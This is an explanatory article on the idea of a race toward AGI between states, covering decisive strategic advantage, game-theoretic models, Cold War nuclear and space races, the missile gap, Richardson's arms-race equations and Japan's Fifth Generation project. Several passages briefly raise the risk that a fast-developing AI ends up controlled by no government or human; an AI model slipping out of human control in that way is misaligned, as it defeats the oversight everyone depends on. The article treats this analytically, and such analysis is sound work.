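# The race toward AGI between states: changing leads, rivalry and cooperation

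## What a race toward AGI between states is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a competent human. A race toward AGI between states is a competition in which governments try to get it before their rivals do because they believe coming first is worth much more than coming second. Politicians who speak of such a race mostly mean the United States and China. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and compared the contest to the race to the Moon. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects similar language from both parties in Congress and rejects it. Whether any state is racing to AGI is still disputed, partly because people use the word "race" for different things.

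Definitions of AGI also vary. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it as AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the US research organisation RAND, requires only that AI can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Two states using different definitions could disagree about whether one of them had already won. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, but the lower-case word keeps its older, narrower meaning.

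### Races, arms races and ordinary competition

A race in the strict sense has a finish line and a prize for whoever crosses it first, as the race to the Moon did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include a finish line in their definition of racing, and remark that "there is no GDP race". A country can always grow its economy further, so no level of output would end such a race.

In an arms race, each side builds up its forces because the other does, and this can go on for decades with no finish line. States also modernise their forces in quiet times, so the political scientist Michael Wallace identified arms races by how fast defence budgets grow. Budgets have historically grown by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, by his test, they grow by more than 10 percent, and sometimes by 20 to 25. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues that spending on military AI does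 not meet this test. It also argues that "arms" is the wrong word, because AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile. Its finding on spending is five years old and concerns military budgets, so we can conclude little from it about the much larger commercial build-up.

Ordinary economic competition also has no end, but the runner-up can still do well, and one country's customers gain from another country's inventions. Arbel and Tokson think the AI market works this way. Users switch between models according to cost and convenience, and AI products have few of the network effects (a product becoming more useful as more people use it) that let an early leader keep a market.

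So the case for calling AGI a race in the strict sense depends on there being a prize that second place cannot share.

### Decisive strategic advantage

That prize is usually taken to be a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a level of advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". People who think AGI would give a country this advantage argue that if AI can do most work, including research, very many copies of it could speed up science and industry together. They expect the country that controlled those copies to turn its economic superiority into military superiority.

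In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this conclusion for the sake of argument, so that they can criticise racing on its own terms, and set out what it would require. The gain in military power would have to be sudden. If it were gradual, rivals would keep rough parity through their own projects, or would see the danger early and interfere. The AI would also have to break nuclear deterrence, because a state that can still destroy the leader's cities is not at the leader's mercy.

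Critics doubt both conditions. On deterrence, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. On the leap, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that if levels of AI capability were numbered, level 30 might dominate level 15 but not level 29. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some point one level dominates the level just below it. The follower can also steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres before the lead grows.

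The best reply is that there could be an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI improves AI so fast that a short head start becomes an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, but add that such fast development would also make it more likely that no government stayed in control of the result, in which case nobody would hold the advantage.

None of this shows conclusively whether a decisive advantage is attainable. If it is, the country in second place may lose its independence, and racing looks worth almost any sacrifice. If it is not, the other countries may eventually catch up, and the winner's position is closer to the one Arbel and Tokson describe, a valuable lead in one more globally competitive industry.

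### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The size of a lead therefore matters a lot, and people measure it in at least three ways. The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower on some scale at a given date. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped advancing.

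Suppose the leader scores 100 on an index of AI capability and the follower scores 60, a score the leader passed a year ago. The gap is 40 points and the lag is 12 months. The follower is gaining 5 points a month, so its catch-up time, the time it needs to reach the leader's current score, is 8 months. This is shorter than the lag because the follower can read the leader's papers and avoid approaches that failed. Over the next year, the follower keeps the same pace and reaches 120, while the leader climbs steadily to 180.

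| | Now | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 100 | 180 |
| Follower's score | 60 | 120 |
| Capability gap | 40 points | 60 points |
| Lag | 12 months | 9 months |
| Catch-up time | 8 months | 12 months |

The gap has widened and the lag has shrunk. The lag is now nine months, since the leader passed 120 three months into the year. Two officials could report opposite trends from the same data and both be right. The gap also depends on the scale, so stretching the top of the index would widen it without changing the lag. Catch-up time is perhaps what a government most wants to know, but it is the hardest to observe because leaders do not stop. It can also change suddenly. If a chip shortage cut the follower's pace to 2 points a month, its catch-up time today would jump from 8 months to 20, while the gap and the lag stayed the same.

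A decisive advantage would depend as much on how many months the rival lagged behind as on the gap in capability. If the leader needed 18 months to turn better AI into working weapons, a 9-month lead would not be enough, unless progress had become so fast that nine months made an enormous difference in capability.

There is no single agreed index of who is ahead, though all this assumes one. *AI and Arms Races*, a commentary from the think tank CEPA, asks how anyone would measure a lead. A country may have the best models but depend on others for the chips that run them, or lack the electricity to run them widely. It may publish less research than a rival, or publish more while others build on it. Arbel and Tokson expect the bottlenecks to lie in hardware, industrial capacity and power, where American laboratories' competitors may have an advantage. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that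 the United States may be concentrating on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) and China on spreading AI through its economy. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) similarly describes the two countries as following different paths to leadership.

How widely a state adopts AI may well matter most in the end. According to the CNAS article, Britain and Germany industrialised early and more than doubled their output per person from 1830 to 1890, while Russia's rose by 7 percent, even though the steam engine was known there.

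### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether a state should race depends partly on what it expects its rival to do, and game theory is the usual tool for such problems. Its central concept is the equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium is stable even if no player likes it best.

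Suppose two countries each choose once whether to race or hold back, without seeing the other's choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum state the case for racing with the payoffs below. Country 1's payoff is listed first, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Country 1 races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

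If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Country 1 therefore does better by racing in both cases. The same is true for Country 2, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either country could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing. A promise to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so the countries would need penalties large enough to make racing the worse choice.

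The stag hunt comes from Rousseau, and the political scientist Robert Jervis brought it to bear on arms competition. Hunters who all stay at their posts trap a stag and eat well. A hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets the rabbit, and the others get nothing. Katzke and Futerman, who use the name "trust dilemma", think a race to superintelligence has this form:

| Stag hunt | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
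|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Country 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Country 1 now does best by holding back if its rival does too (a payoff of 10 rather than 2), but it still does best by racing if its rival races (1 rather than 0). There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both countries prefer the first. Doubt about whether the other will hold back can keep them from reaching it.

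The payoffs determine how confident each country must be that the other will hold back. Let *q* be Country 1's estimate of the probability that Country 2 will hold back. For Country 1, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so holding back is better once *q* exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman can therefore argue that verification, meaning checks that each side is keeping its promise, could suffice even if it were far from perfect.

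Their table makes being left behind only one point worse than a mutual race, which is hard to reconcile with their own premise that falling under a rival's total power is as bad as anything that can happen to a state. If the payoff for being left behind is −20 instead of 0, *q* must exceed 72 percent. The game is still a stag hunt, but cooperation is much more fragile. Jervis (1978) points out in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a hunter who will starve without food today may chase the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions.

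Which game fits AGI? Abraham and colleagues reduce the question to one inequality. Let *A* be the value of coming first, *B* the value of coming second, *c* the cost to both countries if either develops AGI recklessly, and *x* the chance, below one half, that a cautious country still beats a reckless one. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and mutual caution becomes an equilibrium when the inequality runs the other way. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, which makes the left side 2. Two cautious countries can each expect 6, and a country that accelerates alone can expect 8 − *c*. If the shared cost is 1, acceleration yields 7 and restraint collapses. If it is 3, acceleration yields 5 and restraint can hold. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in both cases. The term *A* − *B* is where decisive strategic advantage enters: shrink the prize for coming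 first, and a smaller danger is enough to make restraint stable.

A philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar result based on the probability of catastrophe. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of disaster turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the chance must be 50 percent. Nobody knows the true values, so governments act on their own estimates, and the same technology could put one pair of leaders in a prisoner's dilemma and their successors in a stag hunt.

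### The security dilemma

States that want only to be safe can still frighten each other, because many of the things a state does to protect itself make others less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbours. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also raid rivals' coasts and cut off their trade.

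Jervis also quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that if only Britain built one, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and the money would be wasted. The author therefore thought the balance favoured building. Jervis points out that the memorandum left out the possibility that neither side would build.

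Jervis argues that the security dilemma eases when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and when defending is easier than attacking. AI makes the first condition hard to meet, because the same general-purpose model can serve a hospital or a military command. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is also harder to count than planes and missiles, and they expect rivals to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power. It is still unclear whether AI favours attack or defence. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race makes matters worse, because each side then sees the other's investment as proof of hostile intent.

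### Firms and states

The games above treat each country as one player, and Abraham and colleagues explicitly assume that governments steer the choice, but private firms build most frontier models. States fund research, restrict exports and investment, and negotiate with one another. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the only real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

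A country's position therefore combines the positions of its firms, and is often just that of its best one. It can stay the same while the firms change places. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google, which left the United States still in the lead. Knowledge also crosses borders through firms. The Chinese company DeepSeek built some of its models on Meta's Llama, and Meta reportedly assigned engineers to work out DeepSeek's methods. A government that wants to hold back has to get its firms to do the same, and if it wants to race, it may find that they have been helping the other side.

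The historical and current cases bear on what causes a leader to lose its lead and when rivals cooperate, including rivals that are still competing.

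## The nuclear and space races, 1945 to 1975

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. People who call for an American Manhattan Project for AGI often have this four-year monopoly in mind, so it matters how much the monopoly helped the United States and why it ended.

### The atomic monopoly

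The American nuclear monopoly was at first a smaller advantage than it looked, because the United States had so few bombs: 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. These figures come from Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's book of the same name. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who spied for Moscow, let Soviet leaders know how small the stockpile was. Stalin took a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe to show that the bomb did not frighten him.

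In a 2018 interview with the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Holloway described a later study from the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, which concluded that the roughly 1,000 fission bombs the United States had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957, the United States had perhaps 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert, but by then the Soviet Union also had fission and hydrogen bombs.

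Espionage shortened the Soviet project, though Soviet physicists had begun without it. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material, shortly before the German invasion stopped their work. A British report on the bomb reached Moscow that autumn, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. The project stayed small until Hiroshima. Two weeks later Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

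Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, and the Soviet team copied it because that was the quickest route to a weapon. According to Carnegie Quarterly, the best estimates are that the team would have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. Espionage therefore probably shortened the American lead by two or three years.

American analysts did not expect a Soviet bomb so soon. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), in October 1946 they expected one between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 the most probable date, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little high-grade uranium ore in the Soviet Union, and on Western controls on equipment exports.

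The analysts also had reports that a factory at Bitterfeld in East Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity can separate uranium metal from its ore, and 30 tons was enough to produce as much as 60 tons of uranium a month. This was good evidence that the Soviet Union had found a way round its ore shortage, but the analysts discounted it because, by their own figures, the country didn't have enough ore.

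### The hydrogen bomb

How far the Soviet Union lagged behind the United States in developing the hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. In November 1952 the United States tested Mike, a two-stage device in which a fission bomb compressed and ignited a separate capsule of fusion fuel. It exploded with the force of more than 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), but it weighed about 80 tons and was no use as a weapon. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested the "layer cake", in which layers of fusion fuel alternated with uranium. Its yield was only 0.4 megatons, but an aircraft could carry it. The Soviet Union tested its own two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after Mike.

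*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) shows that American scientists had political reasons to care what counted as a hydrogen bomb. If the layer cake was a hydrogen bomb and not just an enlarged fission bomb, the Soviet Union was arguably ahead in usable weapons in 1953, and those who had opposed a crash programme in the United States had squandered a lead. Both the layer cake and Mike got about 80 percent of their energy from fission, so that ratio doesn't settle the matter. But the two-stage design used in Mike gave far more energy per kilogram of bomb, and designers could scale it up almost without limit.

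Spying explains less about the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Fuchs last had contact with American work on the weapon in 1946, five years before Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the two-stage design. Most of what he passed on about the hydrogen bomb concerned an earlier scheme that did not work. The physicist Hans Bethe thought this information useless to the Soviet Union or even misleading, while Teller pointed out that Fuchs had worked on using radiation to compress fuel, a principle of the later design. Historians still disagree about how Soviet scientists arrived at the two-stage design, and Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* describes three rival explanations. Holloway thinks they found it independently. He cites a letter of November 1955 in which the project's leaders told the Soviet government that they didn't know whether the Americans had the same idea, but thought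 they did because of the size of the American explosions.

Even without blueprints, the follower had learned from the leader that a very large bomb was possible. Steury makes the same point about the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and thinks American forecasters failed to allow for it.

### From Sputnik to the Moon

The Soviet Union took the early lead in rockets. It flew an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket in October to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American newspaper readers had reason to be surprised, but the American programme was not far behind. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, note that *The New York Times* was then reporting that an American launch seemed likely in 1958.

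| Achievement | First | Second | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | 3 years |
| ICBM flown over a long range | USSR, August 1957 | US, November 1958 | 1 year 3 months |
| Satellite | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | USSR, April 1961 | US, February 1962 | 10 months |
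| People on the Moon | US, July 1969 | None | None |

The United States overtook the Soviet Union in space partly by choosing a new goal. In April 1961 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun advised the White House that a Moon landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had, so the Soviet head start would matter little. President Kennedy announced the goal the next month. The Soviet Union built a Moon rocket, the N1, but all four launches between 1969 and 1972 failed, and it gave up the attempt. The United States stopped flying to the Moon after December 1972. Winning the race brought it a great deal of prestige but no lasting power over the Soviet Union.

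### The missile gap

Sputnik also convinced many Americans that they were losing the more dangerous race to build intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In December 1957 US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper in June treated his claim as fact.

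The agencies made their main forecast in an estimate approved in February 1960. Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history that the agency released in 2011, set it beside the number of launchers that later analysis established:

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
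| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. The analysts had not identified any deployed launch sites. They based the forecast on how many missiles one or two factories could produce and on the Soviet Union's continued testing of its first ICBM, which they took as a sign that it meant to deploy the missile widely. But the Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better one.

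Some evidence did support the correct conclusion. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more test flights between November 1958 and July 1959. When it met in August 1959, it counted 15 and concluded that the pace was "deliberate". The agencies dropped the idea that there was a crash programme but kept their high estimates.

They also disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted. The Air Force, which was building America's own ICBMs, believed the Soviets sought decisive superiority and gave the highest long-term forecast. The other agencies thought the Soviets would stop at a force large enough to deter an attack or to strike first. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates said there was no missile gap. He explained that analysts were now estimating what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. Senators suspected that the administration had changed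 its method to get a more reassuring estimate, and Kennedy campaigned on the gap that autumn.

Photographs from Corona, a secret American reconnaissance satellite, settled the matter. The United States recovered the first film in August 1960. By Military Wiki's account, the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, themselves examined the pictures in January 1961 and found none of the large launchers. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has since published. The Air Force still dissented, putting the number at about 50. By then the agencies had good coverage of more than half the areas where missiles were likely. Their new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125 launchers, and the true figure was 91.

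The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. Most of the Soviet missile force could not reach the United States.

Meanwhile the United States had overtaken the Soviet missile force it feared. Gilpatric said publicly in October 1961 that the United States had dozens of ICBMs, 96 missiles on six Polaris submarines and 600 heavy bombers. The build-up continued anyway. Kennedy had already asked Congress in March for more Polaris submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs faster, and by 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. Holloway says the Soviet leaders decided after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that they had to match American numbers. They had no military target list that required it, but thought the Americans would not otherwise treat them as equals. RealClearHistory's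 *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) traces patterns that lasted throughout the Cold War to the mistaken estimates.

### Richardson's equations

An American build-up against imagined missiles, followed by a Soviet build-up against real ones, looks like a loop in which each side's arms lead to more on the other side. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began to write equations for such loops while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives them in this form, where *x* and *y* are the arms of countries A and B:

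d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is the rate at which A's arms grow. The term *ky* is A's reaction to B's arms, so a fearful country has a high *k*. The term −*ax* is "fatigue", the slowing effect of cost, which increases with A's own arsenal. The constant *g* is "grievance", hostility that would make A arm even if B had no arms. In the second equation, *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding constants for B.

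Growth stops when both left sides are zero. A's arms are then (*ky* + *g*)/*a*, which means that A adds *k*/*a* weapons for each extra weapon B has. B likewise adds *l*/*b* for each extra weapon A has. If A builds one more weapon, B's response leads A to add a further *kl*/*ab*. When this fraction is below 1, that is, when

*ab* > *kl*

each round of responses is smaller than the last and the two countries settle. When it is above 1, the rounds get larger.

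If *a* = *b* = 1, *k* = *l* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = 1, then *ab* is 1 and *kl* is 0.25, so the race is stable. Starting from nothing, each country at first adds arms at a rate of 1 unit a year. Once each has 1 unit, the rate is 0.5 − 1 + 1 = 0.5. At 2 units it is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and they stop adding arms. If both started with 3 units, they would disarm towards 2.

If *k* and *l* rise to 1.5 and the other values stay the same, *kl* is 2.25. Each country again starts by adding 1 unit a year, but it adds 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 a year when both have 2 units, and 6 a year when both have 10. Each has about 22 units after five years and about 295 after ten.

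The stable example can also include an error like the missile gap. If A believes that B has twice the arms it really has, *k* in effect doubles to 1. A then settles at 4 units instead of 2, and B settles at 3, even though B has made no mistake. If both countries make the same error, *kl* equals *ab*, so there is no resting point and each adds 1 unit a year forever.

The original equations leave out such errors because they assume that each country reacts immediately to the other's true arsenal. Governments in the model also cannot bluff, negotiate or decide that they have enough weapons. Richardson described the equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The model has no finish line, so it may suit a long competition in military AI better than a race for a single prize.

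Later versions fill some of these gaps. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a time lag and finds that a steady balance can give way to repeated swings as the lag passes certain critical lengths. Adding a third country can also destabilize a stable pair. If fatigue is 1 and each country's reaction to each rival is 0.6, two countries settle but three do not, because each country's combined reaction to its two rivals is 1.2, which exceeds fatigue.

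Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took its exponential growth as support. But spending can also grow exponentially because of each country's own arms industry, or because both countries fear a third. Smith finds only limited evidence of any stable relationship of the kind the equations describe. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both became openly nuclear powers. *Arms Race Modeling*, a statistical study of twelve pairs of countries commonly thought to be in arms races, found that in most pairs each country's spending was independent of the other's. So a government that assumes its rival is reacting to it will often be wrong. The equations are more useful for studying what would make a race escalate without limit than for predicting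 one.

### Cooperation between the rivals

The first attempt at joint control came while the United States was still the only country with nuclear weapons. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, with inspections and with penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side's proposal required the other to take the first risk, and the talks failed.

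Holloway finds that American and Soviet officials held no substantive discussion of the bomb between Hiroshima and the opening of these talks, but he doubts that better diplomacy would have saved the talks. He began his research sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr, who had wanted to tell Stalin about the bomb before its use. He came to think that Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb, although candour might have reduced the bitterness that followed.

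In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis had frightened both the American and Soviet leaders, but their arsenals were far from equal. According to Holloway, the United States had over 20,000 nuclear weapons by 1960 and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many. Underground tests remained legal because distant instruments could not reliably tell small ones from earthquakes, and the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

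The United States and the Soviet Union also cooperated on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, particularly after China's first test in 1964. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted international inspectors. The nuclear powers kept their arsenals but promised to negotiate about disarmament.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit those arsenals until May 1972. By then the Soviet Union had more ICBMs, while the United States had more warheads and bombers. One agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years, and a treaty restricted each side's defences against missiles. Each government promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. Nixon signed both agreements in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining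 of North Vietnam's harbours, so the two countries were cooperating on missiles while backing opposite sides in a war.

At the same summit, with the race to the Moon over, they agreed to join an American and a Soviet spacecraft in orbit, which they did in July 1975 with Apollo–Soyuz. Kennedy had suggested going to the Moon together in 1961 and again in 1963, when either side might still have won, but nothing came of it.

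| | Balance between the two | Recent crisis between them | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | American monopoly | None | International inspectors everywhere |
| Test ban, 1963 | US far ahead | Cuba, 1962 | Distant sensors |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Soviet Union catching up | None | Inspectors in non-nuclear states |
| Arms limits, 1972 | Rough parity | None | Satellites |
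| Apollo–Soyuz, agreed 1972 | Moon race over | None | Engineers working together |

Only the test ban came shortly after a crisis, and the two sides had not yet reached parity when they signed it. They had reached it by the time they agreed to the 1972 limits. Verification mattered more consistently, since it determined what the two arms control agreements covered. The test ban covered the explosions that instruments could detect from abroad. The 1972 freeze covered launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not count. Both sides then competed by fitting several warheads to each missile.

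### Where the nuclear analogy fails

A nuclear power could be far behind its rival and still deter it, because it needed only enough bombs to inflict unacceptable damage in return. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could break deterrence. If it did, a state that was behind in AI could not rely on a smaller capability to deter the leader, and it would have more reason to sabotage the leader's project while it still could.

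The materials differ too. Every nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, but the American attempt to corner the world's uranium still failed within a few years. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so control over chips might be even harder to sustain. Detection is also likely to be harder. According to the National Security Archive, the United States had an interim network for detecting nuclear tests running by the spring of 1949, months before the first Soviet test, and American aircraft soon picked up radioactive debris from that test. Satellite images can show large data centres, but not what the models inside them can do.

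Another difference is that states may not be racing to AGI at all. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI development does not yet have the secrecy or the technology controls of the nuclear race, and that China is not obviously acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They compare the claims of some technology companies to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force's missile forecasts look like such a case, though its analysts may well have believed them.

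Finally, atomic bombs have no aims of their own. The dangers of the nuclear race were war and falling behind, but for AI, Rendall and colleagues add the danger that no human controls the winning system. This should give rivals a stronger common interest than they had in 1946. In a small Cold War precedent, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want states to share AI safety methods in the same way. But unlike a lock, which does not make a bomb more powerful, a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful to a rival's army.

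## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the theory of leapfrogging

Governments first competed over AI in the 1980s, when Japan was the rival that worried Americans. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason with stored knowledge. The United States, Britain and the European Community soon started their own programmes. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) compares the episode with today's contest between the United States and China. Japan did not take the lead. Economists call it leapfrogging when a follower passes a leader. They have worked out conditions under which this happens, and the Japanese project met only some of them.

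### The bet on logic programming

Engineers had numbered the earlier generations of computers by their parts: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then chips with more and more components. MITI wanted the fifth to differ in how it worked. According to an official overview reprinted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), the project's planners held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981 and settled on logic programming and parallel processing.

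In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given that Anna is Ben's mother, that Ben is Carla's father, and that a parent's mother is a grandmother, it can work out that Anna is Carla's grandmother. Each use of a rule is one logical inference. Ordinary computers of the time carried out one instruction after another, but a logic program often has many rules that could be tried at once, so the planners thought it would suit a machine with many processors. They aimed to build a prototype with 1,000 processors that made between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second.

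MITI paid for a central laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), and Japanese computer manufacturers lent it staff. The researchers started with Prolog, a logic programming language, but Prolog had no way to express which steps could run at the same time. They replaced it with their own language, KL1. When several rules apply, a KL1 program commits to one, whereas a Prolog program would go back to try the others. This made it easier to spread the work over many processors, but programmers lost the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive.

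The project took 11 years instead of the planned ten and cost about 54 billion yen ($417 million), according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). In its tenth year, 90 people worked on it at ICOT and 500 more at companies.

### The replies from America and Europe

Sources disagree on whether Japan meant to overtake anyone. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, say that MITI was paying for basic research to benefit the whole world, and that industrial competitiveness was never the goal. They wrote after the project had failed commercially, when this was convenient to believe. But some foreign observers had described it in similar terms at the start. A 1983 *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* calls the project an attempt to break the habit of copying foreign technology. In his *Report* (1992), the computer scientist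 Ehud Shapiro recalled writing at about that time that the Japanese hoped to gain prestige and answer the charge that they only exploited other people's knowledge.

The book under review in 1983, by the writer Pamela McCorduck and the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, was much more alarming. Feigenbaum was known for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying rules taken from that specialist. He and McCorduck warned that Japan could become the dominant industrial power and leave America "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) argues that Feigenbaum used Japan to revive American funding for AI, which had collapsed in the 1970s. In a speech in Tokyo in 1981, Feigenbaum had praised the project and called for more international collaboration. He then toured American computer science departments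 at his own expense to warn them about it.

American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started a programme called Strategic Computing, Britain started the Alvey programme, and the European Community started ESPRIT. The governments' programmes compare with Japan's as follows:

| Programme | Start | Size |
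|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 | $417 million over 11 years |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983 | $600 million planned for the first five years |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983 | £350 million planned over five years |
| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | $1.5 billion planned over five years |

Japan's Fifth Generation project alarmed other countries, but it was smaller than their own programmes. Japan spent about $38 million a year on average, while the European Community planned to spend $300 million. The comparison is rough because, for example, the figure for Britain's Alvey programme includes about £150 million from industry.

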